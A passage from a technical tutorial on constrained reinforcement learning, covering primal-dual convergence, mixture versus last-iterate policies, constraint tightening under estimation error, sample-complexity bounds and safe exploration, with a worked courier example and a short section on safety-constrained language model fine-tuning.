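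The expected cost of a mixture policy is this average. The proof that it approaches the limit in general treats training as a game between two players, one choosing policies to raise the penalised return L and the other choosing multipliers to lower it. It measures each player by its regret, which is how much worse the player did over K rounds than it would have done with one fixed choice. The policy player is compared with π*, and the multiplier player with the ceiling U:

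policy regret = Σ [ L(π*, λ_k) − L(π_k, λ_k) ]

multiplier regret = Σ [ L(π_k, λ_k) − L(π_k, U) ].

Let R be the sum of the two regrets, J̄ the average return over the K rounds, and ḡ the average of the excess J_C(π_k) − d over the same rounds. The bound on ḡ takes four steps.

1. Adding the regrets cancels the terms L(π_k, λ_k) and leaves R = Σ [ L(π*, λ_k) − L(π_k, U) ].
2. Since π* is feasible, L(π*, λ_k) is at least J(π*) at every multiplier. Dividing by K gives J(π*) − J̄ + U ḡ ≤ R/K.
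3. This does not yet bound ḡ, because policies that break the limit can earn more than π*, which makes J(π*) − J̄ negative. Strong duality caps the extra earnings. The mixture has cost d + ḡ, and a policy with that cost earns at most v(d) + λ*ḡ, so J̄ ≤ J(π*) + λ*ḡ.
4. Combining the two inequalities gives (U − λ*) ḡ ≤ R/K, and therefore

average violation ≤ R / ( K (U − λ*) ).

Each unit of cost above the limit can raise reward by at most λ*, while the multiplier player could have penalized it by U, the largest multiplier allowed. If the policies kept exceeding the limit, the multiplier player would have regret from not choosing U. The bound only works if U is greater than λ*, because at U = λ* the extra reward can offset the whole penalty.

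Jain and colleagues set U to 2/((1−γ)ζ), twice the largest possible value of λ*. They note that, with a single constraint, a designer can find the feasibility margin ζ by solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that minimises the cost and ignores the reward. For suitable step sizes, the regret grows like √K, so the average violation shrinks like 1/√K, and halving the violation takes four times as many rounds.

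However, the constants in their formula are so large that it guarantees the courier's average excess is below 0.1 only after about 8.5 million rounds, although the cycle above balances after ten. The formula has to cover the worst problem with the same γ, ζ and number of actions, so it is a poor guide to how fast any particular problem converges. In practice, the choice of step sizes matters a great deal. On a small gridworld, Jain and colleagues found large differences in both return and violation between settings of the same algorithm. They therefore propose updates based on coin betting, a technique from online optimisation that sizes each step by the success of earlier ones, so the user doesn't have to choose a step size.

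### What a mixture means in use

The courier's mixture has an expected cost of 3, but a policy drawn from it has a cost of 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. If a company draws a new policy for each of ten thousand short runs, the average cost will be close to 3. If it draws one policy and installs it in its whole fleet, the fleet has a 30% chance of exceeding the limit by 7, even though the theorem still holds. Lu and colleagues call this behaviour undesirable for safety-critical applications, and add that a mixture requires storing every policy from training.

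For a small problem, the designer can do better by averaging the occupancy measures of the training policies and recovering a policy by division. This gives a single stationary policy with the same expected cost and return. For the courier, that policy rides fast with probability 0.3 at each step.

This conversion is hard for neural networks because their occupancy measures are not available as a table. Moskovitz and colleagues report that averaging the parameters instead is ineffective for deep networks. Averaging the action probabilities in each state does not work in general either. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proposes an average of the training policies as an alternative to storing multipliers, which is valid if the agent draws one policy and follows it for a long stretch.

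In the monitoring problem, for example, the right proportions are two thirds shuttling, one sixth staying in R1 and one sixth staying in R2. Only one of those policies stays in R1, so averaging the action probabilities gives a one-sixth chance of staying there. An agent following these averages would spend about 27% of its time in each region, but the constraints require 33%.

Most engineers therefore deploy the last iterate, to which the regret bound does not apply. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated robot to walk while keeping its height under a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the robot alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. The behavior an engineer would have deployed depended on when training stopped.

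### Keeping the multipliers running after deployment

If switching between policies produces the right average, an agent can keep switching after training. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* makes the multiplier λ part of the agent's state. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ and trains a single policy π(a | s, λ) to maximise the penalised return for every sampled value. The multiplier does not need to converge during training.

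At deployment, λ starts at 0. The agent follows π(a | s, λ) for a block of steps and measures the cost it incurred. It then raises λ if the cost was over the limit, or lowers it (never below 0) if the cost was under, and starts the next block.

The multiplier λ accumulates past violations. Each block raises λ by at least the step size η times the average excess in that block, so the excesses over K blocks add up to at most λ_K/η. If λ stays bounded, the average excess over all blocks therefore shrinks to zero or below as K grows. A feasibility margin keeps λ bounded because, when λ is very large, the best response stays strictly below the limit and λ decreases.

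The agent's long-run average cost in a single run is therefore within the limit with probability 1, not only in expectation. Its expected average return is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far the cost of a single step can be from the limit.

The theorem assumes a positive feasibility margin, bounded costs, and blocks whose average cost is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. The last assumption usually fails just after a policy switch, when the agent is still moving out of the states where the previous policy left it. An appendix replaces this assumption with a condition on block length. The policy must also actually maximise the penalised return at every multiplier that comes up, which is difficult for a trained network.

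The experiment used a square area with four regions in which the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

The method can satisfy the long-run constraint that its theorem covers and still break the discounted one. Suppose the courier must ride fast on at most 30% of its trips, updates λ after every trip, and uses a step size of 0.1. Each fast trip raises λ by 0.07 and each slow one lowers it by 0.03. If λ starts at 0, the courier rides fast on its first fifteen trips and slows down only once λ exceeds 1. After that, its running total of fast trips is never more than about 11 above the 30% allowed, which is negligible over a million trips. But the discounted cost of the first fifteen trips alone is 7.9, far above the limit of 3. A designer could avoid much of this early excess by starting λ near 1.

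The agent must also be able to measure its cost while it is in use. A robot can count the seconds it spends in a region, but if the cost is a human judgement of harm, people have to keep supplying those judgements. And an evaluator can't test one fixed policy before release, because the agent's behaviour depends on the current value of λ.

Running an ordinary primal-dual method after deployment would produce similar averages, since it also switches between policies. But it has to relearn the policy whenever the multiplier crosses a threshold, while a policy that has already learned a response to every multiplier changes immediately. In the monitoring problem, the primal-dual method's policy changed about 8,000 rollouts after λ₁ rose above 1, and the violation kept growing during that delay.

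### Making the maximiser unique

Both repairs so far accept that no single training policy is right. A third repair changes the problem so that each multiplier has exactly one best policy. It adds a bonus for randomness, the entropy, to the reward. For a courier that rides fast with probability p, the entropy at each step is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is 0 for p = 0 or 1 and largest for p = 0.5. With weight τ on the entropy, the courier chooses p to maximise (1 − λ)p + τH(p). Setting the derivative to zero gives

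p / (1 − p) = exp( (1 − λ)/τ ).

With regularisation, p varies smoothly with λ instead of jumping at λ = 1. For τ = 0.1, the multiplier λ = 1 + 0.1 ln(7/3) ≈ 1.085 gives p = 0.3 exactly. A learner that finds this multiplier and solves the regularised problem gets the optimal feasible policy without mixing policies or switching between them.

In general the bonus distorts the problem, since it pays the agent to choose inferior actions now and then. The loss of return is at most τ ln|A|/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions. To see this, compare the best regularised policy with π*, both under the real limit. The regularised policy has the higher sum of return and entropy bonus, so it can fall behind π* in return by no more than its own bonus. (The courier loses nothing, because with one state and two actions the limit already determines p.)

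So a designer wants a small τ, but a small τ makes the policy very sensitive to the multiplier. At τ = 0.1, setting the courier's λ 0.01 too low raises the cost from 3 to 3.2. At τ = 0.01, the same error raises it to 5.4. Lu and colleagues express this sensitivity as a bound on how fast the slope of D can change, and the bound grows as 1/τ. This trade-off explains much of the difference in speed between the methods below.

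Many algorithms also regularise the multiplier, by adding (τ/2)λ² to the Lagrangian. The extra term pulls λ back towards 0 and damps its oscillations, but it leaves a violation behind. At the solution, λ minimises

−λ ( J_C(π) − d ) + (τ/2) λ².

When the solution for λ lies between 0 and the ceiling, the derivative with respect to λ is zero there, which means J_C(π) − d = τλ. The policy therefore exceeds its limit by exactly τλ, even if the algorithm runs forever and every calculation is exact. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression for each of several constraints in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*.

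For the courier with τ = 0.1, the solution has λ ≈ 1.08 and a cost of about 3.108, which may be tolerable given the limit of 3. The vehicle on the road has a limit of only 0.45 and a much larger λ. With the same τ, it drives fast about 87% of the time, and its cost is about 0.725, more than 60% over the limit. A value of τ that is harmless in one problem can therefore cause a large violation in another. A designer can compensate by training against a stricter limit. For the courier, a limit of about 2.892 produces a true cost of 3.

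### Optimistic updates

The oscillation can also be stopped without regularisation. Moskovitz and colleagues explain its cause with a game in which one player picks x to make the product xy small and the other picks y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size η, the point (x, y) moves to (x − ηy, y + ηx), which is √(1 + η²) times as far from the solution. Each step is at right angles to the line from the point to the solution, so the point circles the solution and drifts outwards.

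An optimistic update replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. The difference between the two gradients estimates how the gradient will change next, and adding it bends the path towards the solution. In the xy game, the players reach the solution if both use this correction, but they still circle it if only one does. This is inconvenient because an engineer would prefer to change only the multiplier update and leave the reinforcement learning algorithm alone.

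The convergence proof in *ReLOAD* treats the constrained problem as a game over occupancy measures, where return and cost are linear. It shows that the last iterate converges to a solution, but for constrained MDPs in general it doesn't say how many steps that takes.

### How much work a feasible last iterate takes

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses versions of both remedies that update the policy and the multiplier together. After about 1/ε⁶ iterations, the regularised method's last policy has a return within ε of the best and exceeds the limit by at most ε. The optimistic method needs only about log²(1/ε) iterations, but this result assumes that all optimal policies visit the states in the same proportions and that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The method's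 speed also depends on a problem-specific constant, and Lu and colleagues object that such constants may be unbounded.

In an experiment with equal step sizes, the last policy of an ordinary primal-dual method violated the constraint. Both methods from Ding and colleagues satisfied it, though the regularised one had a slightly lower return. Ding and colleagues also prove that if ε is small enough, training against a suitably stricter limit makes the last policy satisfy the original constraint.

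Lu and colleagues return to minimising D directly, with an algorithm that regularises both the policy and the multiplier. After the last multiplier update, it discards the current policy and solves the entropy-regularised problem at the final λ. The "last iterate" is therefore a policy recovered from the multiplier, which is possible because the entropy bonus makes that problem's solution unique.

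The number of policy updates this takes depends on how accurately the algorithm solves for the policy between multiplier updates. If it solves almost exactly each time, the total is about 1/ε². If it makes a single policy update each time, the total is about 1/ε⁵, because the policy lags behind the multiplier, which must therefore move in tiny steps.

The lag shrinks if the algorithm solves accurately for the initial multiplier before starting to change it. With n policy updates per multiplier update, the total is then about 1/ε^(2 + 3/2ⁿ), which is 1/ε^3.5 for n = 1 and 1/ε^2.75 for n = 2. In one of the paper's tests, which had one state and two actions as in the courier example, the ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating, while the paper's method converged to zero violation.

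As stated here, these results all assume that the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly. Tran and colleagues study an agent that starts without knowing the transition probabilities and has to explore. It estimates returns optimistically, which leads it to try actions it knows little about. It needs about 1/ε⁶ episodes when the problem fits in a table and the agent reuses all its past data. If it collects fresh data for every policy instead, their formula gives about 1/ε¹⁰.

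| Method | Amount of work for error ε | Factor for a tenfold smaller ε | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ iterations | 1,000,000 | Exact evaluation, one constraint |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log²(1/ε) iterations | Small, but with a problem-dependent constant | Exact evaluation, one constraint, every state a possible start |
| Lu and colleagues, near-exact policy at each multiplier | 1/ε² policy updates | 100 | Exact evaluation, several constraints |
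| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per multiplier | 1/ε⁵ policy updates | 100,000 | Exact evaluation, several constraints |
| Lu and colleagues, the same after an accurate start | 1/ε^3.5 policy updates | About 3,200 | Exact evaluation, several constraints |
| Tran and colleagues, reusing past data | 1/ε⁶ episodes | 1,000,000 | Unknown environment, several constraints |

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, except for the optimistic method. All the methods assume a positive feasibility margin. The rows measure different things, and one iteration with exact evaluation may correspond to a great many episodes of experience.

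Lu and colleagues list the regularised method of Ding and colleagues among those that need every state to be a possible starting state, but Ding and colleagues state their theorem without that condition and present its absence as an advantage. The condition matters in practice because a robot that always starts at its charging station does not satisfy it.

Tran and colleagues improve on earlier work for unknown environments by fixing the ceiling on the multiplier strictly above the regularised multiplier. The best previous analysis, by Müller and colleagues, implied about 1/ε¹⁴ episodes. It let the ceiling grow as ε shrank, which forced τ to be about ε². With a fixed ceiling, the remaining violation is exactly τλ and λ is bounded, so a τ of about ε is small enough.

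Their bound is still too large to be useful in practice. For a tabular problem, it grows as the 16th power of the episode length if everything else stays the same, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes needed for the guarantee by 65,536. For a larger problem, the policy class adds an error that more data does not remove. The guarantee depends on the cube root of this error, so cutting its contribution to a tenth requires a policy class a thousand times more accurate. In a small synthetic problem, the regularised method oscillated much less than the unregularised one over 15,000 policy updates, which supports the mechanism, though not the constants in the bound.

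Unlike the regret bound, these theorems justify deploying a single policy. They still guarantee only ε-feasibility, so exact feasibility requires a stricter limit during training. They also apply only to the algorithm as specified, so they give no guarantee for a training run that uses a different optimiser, drops the regularisation, or stops when the reward curve looks flat.

### Language models

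Language model fine-tuning usually includes a regulariser already. The model receives a prompt x and produces an answer y. A reward r(x, y) scores how helpful the answer is, and a cost C(x, y) scores how harmful it is. Developers commonly subtract a penalty β KL(π‖π_ref) from the reward, where π is the model being fine-tuned, π_ref is the model before fine-tuning, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. The penalty discourages strange answers that happen to score well.

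It also makes the maximiser unique. For a fixed multiplier, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp( (r(x, y) − λ C(x, y)) / β ).

The courier's entropy bonus is the special case of the KL penalty in which π_ref chooses all actions with equal probability. The entropy bonus distorted the problem, so the designer wanted to shrink it, but developers want the KL penalty for its own sake. They can therefore leave β unchanged, and the policy they recover solves the problem they posed.

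The formula also gives D explicitly, as

D(λ) = λd + the average over prompts of β ln E[ exp( (r − λC)/β ) ],

where the expectation E is over answers from π_ref. Developers can therefore estimate D before any fine-tuning, by collecting answers from the original model and scoring them for reward and cost. With one constraint, the rest is a search over a single number.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) turns this into a two-stage training method. It first finds the best multipliers by optimising the explicit dual function, then fine-tunes the model once on the resulting unconstrained problem, so it doesn't have to alternate between updating the model and updating the multipliers. One version uses reward and safety models, and another works directly with preference data.

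Suppose a model has two possible answers to a prompt, a risky one with reward 1 and cost 1 and a refusal with reward 0 and cost 0. The original model gives the risky answer 60% of the time, the limit on expected cost is 0.3, and β is 0.1. The best multiplier is then about 1.125, and the formula gives the risky answer a probability of exactly 0.3.

But the formula describes the policy that perfect fine-tuning would produce. If training moves the log-odds of the risky answer only halfway to that point, the answer's probability is 0.445, almost 50% over the limit. An alternating method would respond by raising λ. With λ fixed in advance, nothing in the second stage corrects the error, so developers have to measure the cost of the finished model. The accuracy of that measurement depends on the safety model. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* acknowledges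 that reward and safety models are imperfect in practice and leaves robustness to their errors for future work.

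## Removing the violation that sampling error leaves

Most of the methods so far need the exact cost of every policy they try. An algorithm that doesn't know the transition probabilities or the costs has to estimate them from data. It can then solve the estimated problem exactly and still return a policy whose true cost exceeds the limit.

Suppose each fast ride costs the courier either 0 or 2, with equal probability, so the true average is still 1. The courier estimates this average from past rides as 0.9. Riding fast with probability p then appears to cost 9p, so the courier sets p to 1/3, and its true expected cost is 3.33. With an estimate of 1.1, it would have stayed within the limit but earned less than it could have. Low estimates are about as common as high ones, so the courier breaks the limit about half the time. More data makes the violations smaller but not less frequent.

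### Solving for a stricter limit

Let Ĵ_C(π) be the expected cost of π in the estimated problem, and let d′ be the limit that the algorithm solves for. The true cost of the returned policy π̂ is then

J_C(π̂) = d′ + [ Ĵ_C(π̂) − d′ ] + [ J_C(π̂) − Ĵ_C(π̂) ].

The first bracket is the optimisation error, or how far the algorithm overshoots the limit in its own estimated problem. For a mixture policy, the regret argument shows that this error shrinks as training goes on. The second bracket is the estimation error, which shrinks only with more data.

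Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the optimisation error is at most e₁ and the estimation error at most e₂. If the algorithm solves for d′ = d − Δ, with Δ at least e₁ + e₂, then

J_C(π̂) ≤ d − Δ + e₁ + e₂ ≤ d

with the same probability. This is constraint tightening. For Δ = 0.3, the courier with the estimate of 0.9 solves 9p = 2.7. That gives p = 0.3 and a true cost of exactly 3, so this Δ covers an underestimate of up to 10%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, about 600 observed fast rides keep the underestimate below 10% with probability 95%. Halving Δ to 0.15 takes about 2,400 rides.

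Vaswani and colleagues use the same split for both of their guarantees. In terms of costs, they allocate the errors as follows.

| Guarantee | Limit solved for | Optimisation error allowed | Estimation error allowed | True cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-feasible | d + 3ε/8 | ε/4 | 3ε/8 | d + ε |
| Strictly feasible | d − Δ | Δ/5 | 4Δ/5 | d |

For ε-feasibility, the algorithm loosens the limit. This keeps the best feasible policy available even if sampling error inflates its estimated cost. It also leaves some room under the limit in the estimated problem, so the multiplier stays bounded even when the real margin ζ is tiny. But the algorithm then works to a limit higher than the real one, so when the limit binds, its policy normally violates the real limit slightly.

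### The error of a policy chosen from the data

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a policy fixed before anyone looks at the data, but the algorithm chose the returned policy partly for its low estimated cost. Suppose that 100 policies all have a true cost of 3.1, and that their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest estimate will typically be around 2.85. An algorithm that searches for a low-cost policy will select the policy with that estimate and report it as feasible.

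The proof therefore needs an error bound that holds for every policy the algorithm might return. Each training policy is the best response to the current multiplier, so Vaswani and colleagues round the multipliers to a finite grid, which limits training to finitely many policies. The number of samples needed for a bound over the whole grid grows only logarithmically with the number of grid points, so the grid can be very fine. They also add a tiny random amount to each reward, which makes the best action in each state unique, as the proof requires. The algorithm returns a mixture of the training policies, whose estimation error is the average of their errors and so obeys the same bound.

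(A designer could also test the finished policy on fresh data, which played no part in choosing it.)

### What tightening costs in reward

Tightening the limit lowers the best available return from v(d) to v(d − Δ). Because v is concave, its slope is at least as steep at the stricter limit. If λ* is the optimal multiplier at d and λ_Δ the optimal multiplier at d − Δ, then

λ* Δ ≤ v(d) − v(d − Δ) ≤ λ_Δ Δ.

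For the courier, both multipliers are 1, so tightening the limit by Δ = 0.3 reduces the return by exactly 0.3. In general, λ*Δ is only a lower bound on the loss. For the courier who chooses a speed u, with reward u and cost u², a limit of 0.1 gives a best return of 1 and a λ* of 5. Tightening the limit by 0.05 reduces the return to about 0.71, a loss of 0.29. The original multiplier gives a lower bound of 0.25 on this loss, and the multiplier at the stricter limit, about 7.1, gives an upper bound of 0.35.

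A designer who knows neither multiplier can use the margin ζ instead. Let π̄ be a policy with cost d − ζ. A mixture that follows π̄ with probability Δ/ζ, and the best feasible policy otherwise, has an expected cost of at most d − Δ. It therefore satisfies the tightened limit, and its return shows that

v(d) − v(d − Δ) ≤ (Δ/ζ) ( v(d) − J(π̄) ) ≤ Δ / ( (1 − γ) ζ ).

The last step assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* uses the same bound for episodes of H steps, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ).

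For the courier with ζ = 3, the last expression bounds the loss at 1.0, over three times the true loss of 0.3, because it uses the largest possible difference in return between the two policies, 10, instead of the actual difference, 3. If ζ were 0.3, the same Δ would equal the whole margin, and the bound would rise to 10. For any larger Δ, no policy would then meet the tightened limit.

Estimation error can nearly double the loss. If the courier estimates the cost of a fast ride as 1.1, it solves 11p = 2.7 and earns 2.45, which is 0.55 below the optimum. The overestimate and the tightening both lower p here. This is why the loss in the analysis of Vaswani and colleagues is 2Δ times the optimal multiplier of the tightened, estimated problem.

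### Why a small margin needs more data

To keep the loss of reward below ε, Δ must be at most about ε(1 − γ)ζ, and the errors it covers must be no larger. Estimation error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so the number of samples must grow as 1/(ε(1 − γ)ζ)². An estimation error of about ε is small enough for ε-feasibility, so strict feasibility takes about 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² times as many samples.

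A cleverer algorithm can't avoid this factor. To see why, suppose that even the courier's slowest ride has some accident risk, so that always riding slow has a total cost of 2.97 and earns nothing. The limit is 3, so ζ is 0.03. Always riding fast earns 10 and has a cost of either 3 or 3.0009, and the courier doesn't know which. If the cost is 3, always riding fast is optimal. If it is 3.0009, the courier must ride slow about 3% of the time to stay within the limit, which lowers its return by about 0.3. To be strictly feasible and within less than 0.3 of the best return in either case, the courier has to tell these two costs apart.

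Vaswani and colleagues use this difficulty to prove a lower bound for every algorithm. They construct a reference problem and, for each state-action pair, a variant that differs from it in a single transition probability. To return a strictly feasible, near-optimal policy for every one of these problems, an algorithm must distinguish between them. This takes as many simulator queries as their own algorithm needs, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

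Researchers have since found the same gap between the two guarantees in other settings. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) covers problems with too many states to list, assuming that the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in m known features of the state and action. Its analysis works with any solver for ordinary MDPs, as long as the solver's error and the error in evaluating a policy are both at most f. Tightening the limit by 4f then gives a strictly feasible mixture whose return is within 16f/((1 − γ)ζ) of the best. With the courier's numbers, if the limit is tightened by 0.3, the bound on the loss is 4, which is more than the courier can earn. The formula shows how the loss scales, but it isn't a good way to predict the loss in a particular problem.

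Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, limit the long-run average cost per step. Their algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ close to 1, so the tightening must also cover the difference between discounted and average costs. They tighten the limit by εζ/32 and show that the optimisation, estimation and discounting errors together use at most three quarters of that. The number of samples depends on L, the sum of a bound on how much the starting state can affect accumulated reward or cost and a bound on the expected number of steps before the agent settles into states it keeps revisiting.

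| Work | Setting | ε-feasible | Strictly feasible | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | Discounted, simulator | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | 1 / ((1 − γ)ζ)² |
| Liu, Yang and Vaswani | Discounted, m linear features, simulator | m² / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | m² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²) | 1 / ((1 − γ)ζ)² |
| Wei and colleagues | Long-run average, simulator | SAL / ε² | SAL / (ε²ζ²) | 1 / ζ² |
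| *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* | Episodes of H steps, no simulator | SAH³ / ε² | SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) | (H / ζ)² |

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the table omits constants and logarithmic factors. The first three rows count simulator queries and the last counts episodes.

In every row, the extra factor in the last column is (largest possible expected cost / ζ)². With costs between 0 and 1 per step, the largest possible expected cost is 1/(1 − γ) in the first two rows, 1 in the third and H in the fourth. The courier's margin is 30% of the largest cost, so strict feasibility takes about 11 times as much data as ε-feasibility. With a margin of 1%, it would take 10,000 times as much.

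The evidence that these rates are the best possible varies. Wei and colleagues prove lower bounds that also contain 1/ζ², but one of them covers only algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often, and their upper bounds need an extra assumption about the variance of returns. For the linear case, the dependence on m, ε and ζ is only conjectured to be optimal. The lower bound for simulators also applies to the online setting, because anyone with a simulator can run an online algorithm in it.

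The rates also omit very large constants. With one state, two actions, the courier's γ and ζ, ε = 0.3 and 95% confidence, the formulas of Vaswani and colleagues require hundreds of billions of simulated transitions for each action. The courier needed about 600 rides for Δ = 0.3. Much of the difference comes from Δ, which their theorem sets to ε(1 − γ)ζ/20, or 0.0045 here (the proof sketch uses half of that). The general analysis must hold for the hardest problem of this size, and the courier's problem is close to the easiest.

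An algorithm also needs a value for ζ to choose Δ. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate ζ to within a factor of 2 with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) additional queries, so a small margin takes many queries to estimate as well as to use.

### When violations cancel

The courier's 600 fast rides put people at risk if they happen on real streets rather than in a simulator, where they would harm nobody. The policies that the courier follows while learning on real streets therefore matter too.

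Online learning papers do report the violation during learning, but many of them let slack cancel excess, as Ding and colleagues' measure does. If the agent follows policy π_k in episode k, there are two natural totals over K episodes:

weak violation = max( 0, Σ ( J_C(π_k) − d ) )

strong violation = Σ max( 0, J_C(π_k) − d ).

Suppose the courier rides fast with probability 0.6 in odd-numbered episodes and never in even-numbered ones. Its expected cost then alternates between 6, which is twice the limit, and 0. After 1,000 episodes, the strong violation is 1,500, but the weak violation is 0. The usual measure of reward regret is also 0, because the average return of 3 equals the best feasible return. Weak violation and reward regret, the two standard measures, are therefore the same as for a courier that has learned perfectly.

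For a returned mixture, which averages its members' costs anyway, the weak total is the right measure. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* uses it for this purpose. Its algorithm deliberately underestimates costs while it learns, so that it will explore, and it tightens the limit by Δ to compensate. The resulting bound on the average violation has the form

(a constant) × √( SAH³/K ) + optimisation error − Δ.

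The first term is the average estimation error. It is large at first, when the policies may well break the limit, and shrinks as K grows. Eventually Δ exceeds the other two terms, and the average over all episodes is within the limit because the later episodes offset the early excess. This helps whoever deploys the mixture, but not anyone harmed during the early episodes.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) traces the cancellation to the oscillation of primal-dual methods. A more careful analysis of the same algorithm wouldn't remove that oscillation. Methods that solve a linear program for each episode already had bounds on the strong violation, but primal-dual methods need less computation and are easier to scale.

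They regularise both the policy and the multiplier, which stops the oscillation. They combine this with optimistic exploration in an unknown environment and prove that the strong violation grows more slowly than K. The average excess per episode therefore tends to 0, and this time cautious episodes do not offset violations in the average. For any fixed amount, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by more than that amount also tends to 0. In small test environments, the strong violation of their algorithm levelled off, while that of unregularised methods did not.

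The proven rate is very slow. Tran and colleagues derive an episode count of 1/ε¹⁴ from this analysis, so running a thousand times as many episodes reduces the bound on the average excess by a factor of only about 1.6. No particular episode is guaranteed to be within the limit, and the total violation may keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

### Exploring from a policy known to be safe

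To keep every episode within the limit, the agent must start with a policy already known to be feasible, because it has no data before the first episode. It can then explore by departing from that policy only as far as it can be confident of staying within the limit.

Suppose that the courier considers a candidate policy with an estimated cost of 3.0 and an error bound of 0.6. The true cost could be as high as 3.6. The courier also knows a safe policy, always riding slow, whose cost is 0. At the start of each episode, it follows the safe policy with probability w and the candidate otherwise. The worst-case expected cost is

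(1 − w) × 3.6 + w × 0,

which is at most 3 if w is at least 1/6. As data accumulate, the error bound shrinks and so does the weight on the safe policy. At an error bound of 0.1, a weight of about 3% is enough.

The weight the safe policy needs depends heavily on how far its cost is below the limit. If its cost were 2.5, it would need a weight of about 55%, because each episode that follows it would free up only 0.5 for exploration. The courier must also be right about the safe policy's cost. If the courier assumes it is 0 when it is really 1, a weight of 1/6 gives a worst case of 3.17, and the guarantee fails.

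Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, turn this idea into a complete learning algorithm, OptPess-LP, for problems with finitely many states and actions. They use the mixture with the safe policy only in their proof, to show that a good enough policy is always available.

1. It estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all earlier episodes. If the agent has taken an action n times in a given state and at a given step, the error bound for each estimate is β = √(Z/n), where Z is a logarithmic factor.
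2. It raises each estimated cost by (1 + HS)β. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself. The HS covers errors in the transition probabilities, because each of the S probabilities may be off by β, and a wrong next state can change the remaining cost by at most H.
3. It solves a linear program for the policy with the highest reward among those whose raised cost is within the limit.
4. If the data are still too scarce for this, it runs the safe policy. It does so until the safe policy's own raised cost has fallen below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit.

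With high probability, the raised cost of a policy is at least its true cost, so every policy that passes step 3 is feasible. This pessimism alone would discourage exploration, because actions that the agent has rarely tried have the largest error bounds and so look the most dangerous. The algorithm therefore also raises the estimated rewards of these actions, and raises them more when the safe policy's cost is close to the limit.

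Suppose the courier has only ridden slow, and the raised total cost of always riding fast is 30, while the true cost is 10. The courier may ride fast with probability 0.1. As these rides provide data, the raised cost falls towards 10 and the permitted probability rises towards 0.3 without passing it.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit d in all K episodes. Their bound on the total shortfall in reward grows like H³√(S³AK)/(d − d₀), where d₀ is the safe policy's cost. This is about H/(d − d₀) times the bound for a comparable method that allows violations, but the average shortfall per episode still tends to 0 as K grows.

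Liu and colleagues also study the case where the designer knows that some policy has cost d₀ but not which one. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, tightens the limit by an amount that starts large and shrinks like 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs. But this is the weak total, and the proof relies on later tightening to offset earlier errors. They acknowledge that the algorithm breaks the constraint in its first episodes.

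Zero violation can make learning very slow. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP, which its inventors had only analysed, and found that it kept choosing the safe policy for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, keeps the pessimism about costs and adds a second kind of optimism by choosing a policy together with the most favourable transition probabilities that the data allow. These probabilities could make a dangerous policy look safe, so DOPE adds enough to the costs to cover the difference between them and the true ones. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy that DOPE runs is feasible, and its bound on lost reward is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S.

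One of their experiments simulates video streaming from a wireless base station. At each of ten steps, the agent chooses between a fast and a slow service, trying to keep the viewer's buffer from running empty. It may use the fast service for five steps on average, and the safe policy it starts from uses a fifth of that allowance. Averaged over 20 runs, DOPE and OptPess-LP never broke the limit, while an algorithm without pessimism broke it substantially. DOPE's lost reward began to level off during the experiment, while OptPess-LP's was still growing at a constant rate at the end. The algorithm without pessimism learned fastest of the three.

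DOPE also has to run the safe policy alone first, for about S²AH⁴/(d − d₀)² episodes. For the streaming problem, which has 21 buffer levels, this is roughly 550,000 episodes before constants and logarithmic factors. If the safe policy used 90% of the allowance instead of 20%, DOPE would need 64 times as many of these episodes.

| Method | Violation while learning | What the designer must know beforehand |
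|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Average excess tends to 0, without cancellation | That some policy is strictly within the limits |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | Total stays bounded, with cancellation | A cost below the limit that some policy achieves |
| OptPess-LP | None, with probability 1 − δ | A policy strictly within the limit, and its cost |
| DOPE | None, with probability 1 − 5δ | A policy strictly within the limit, and its cost |

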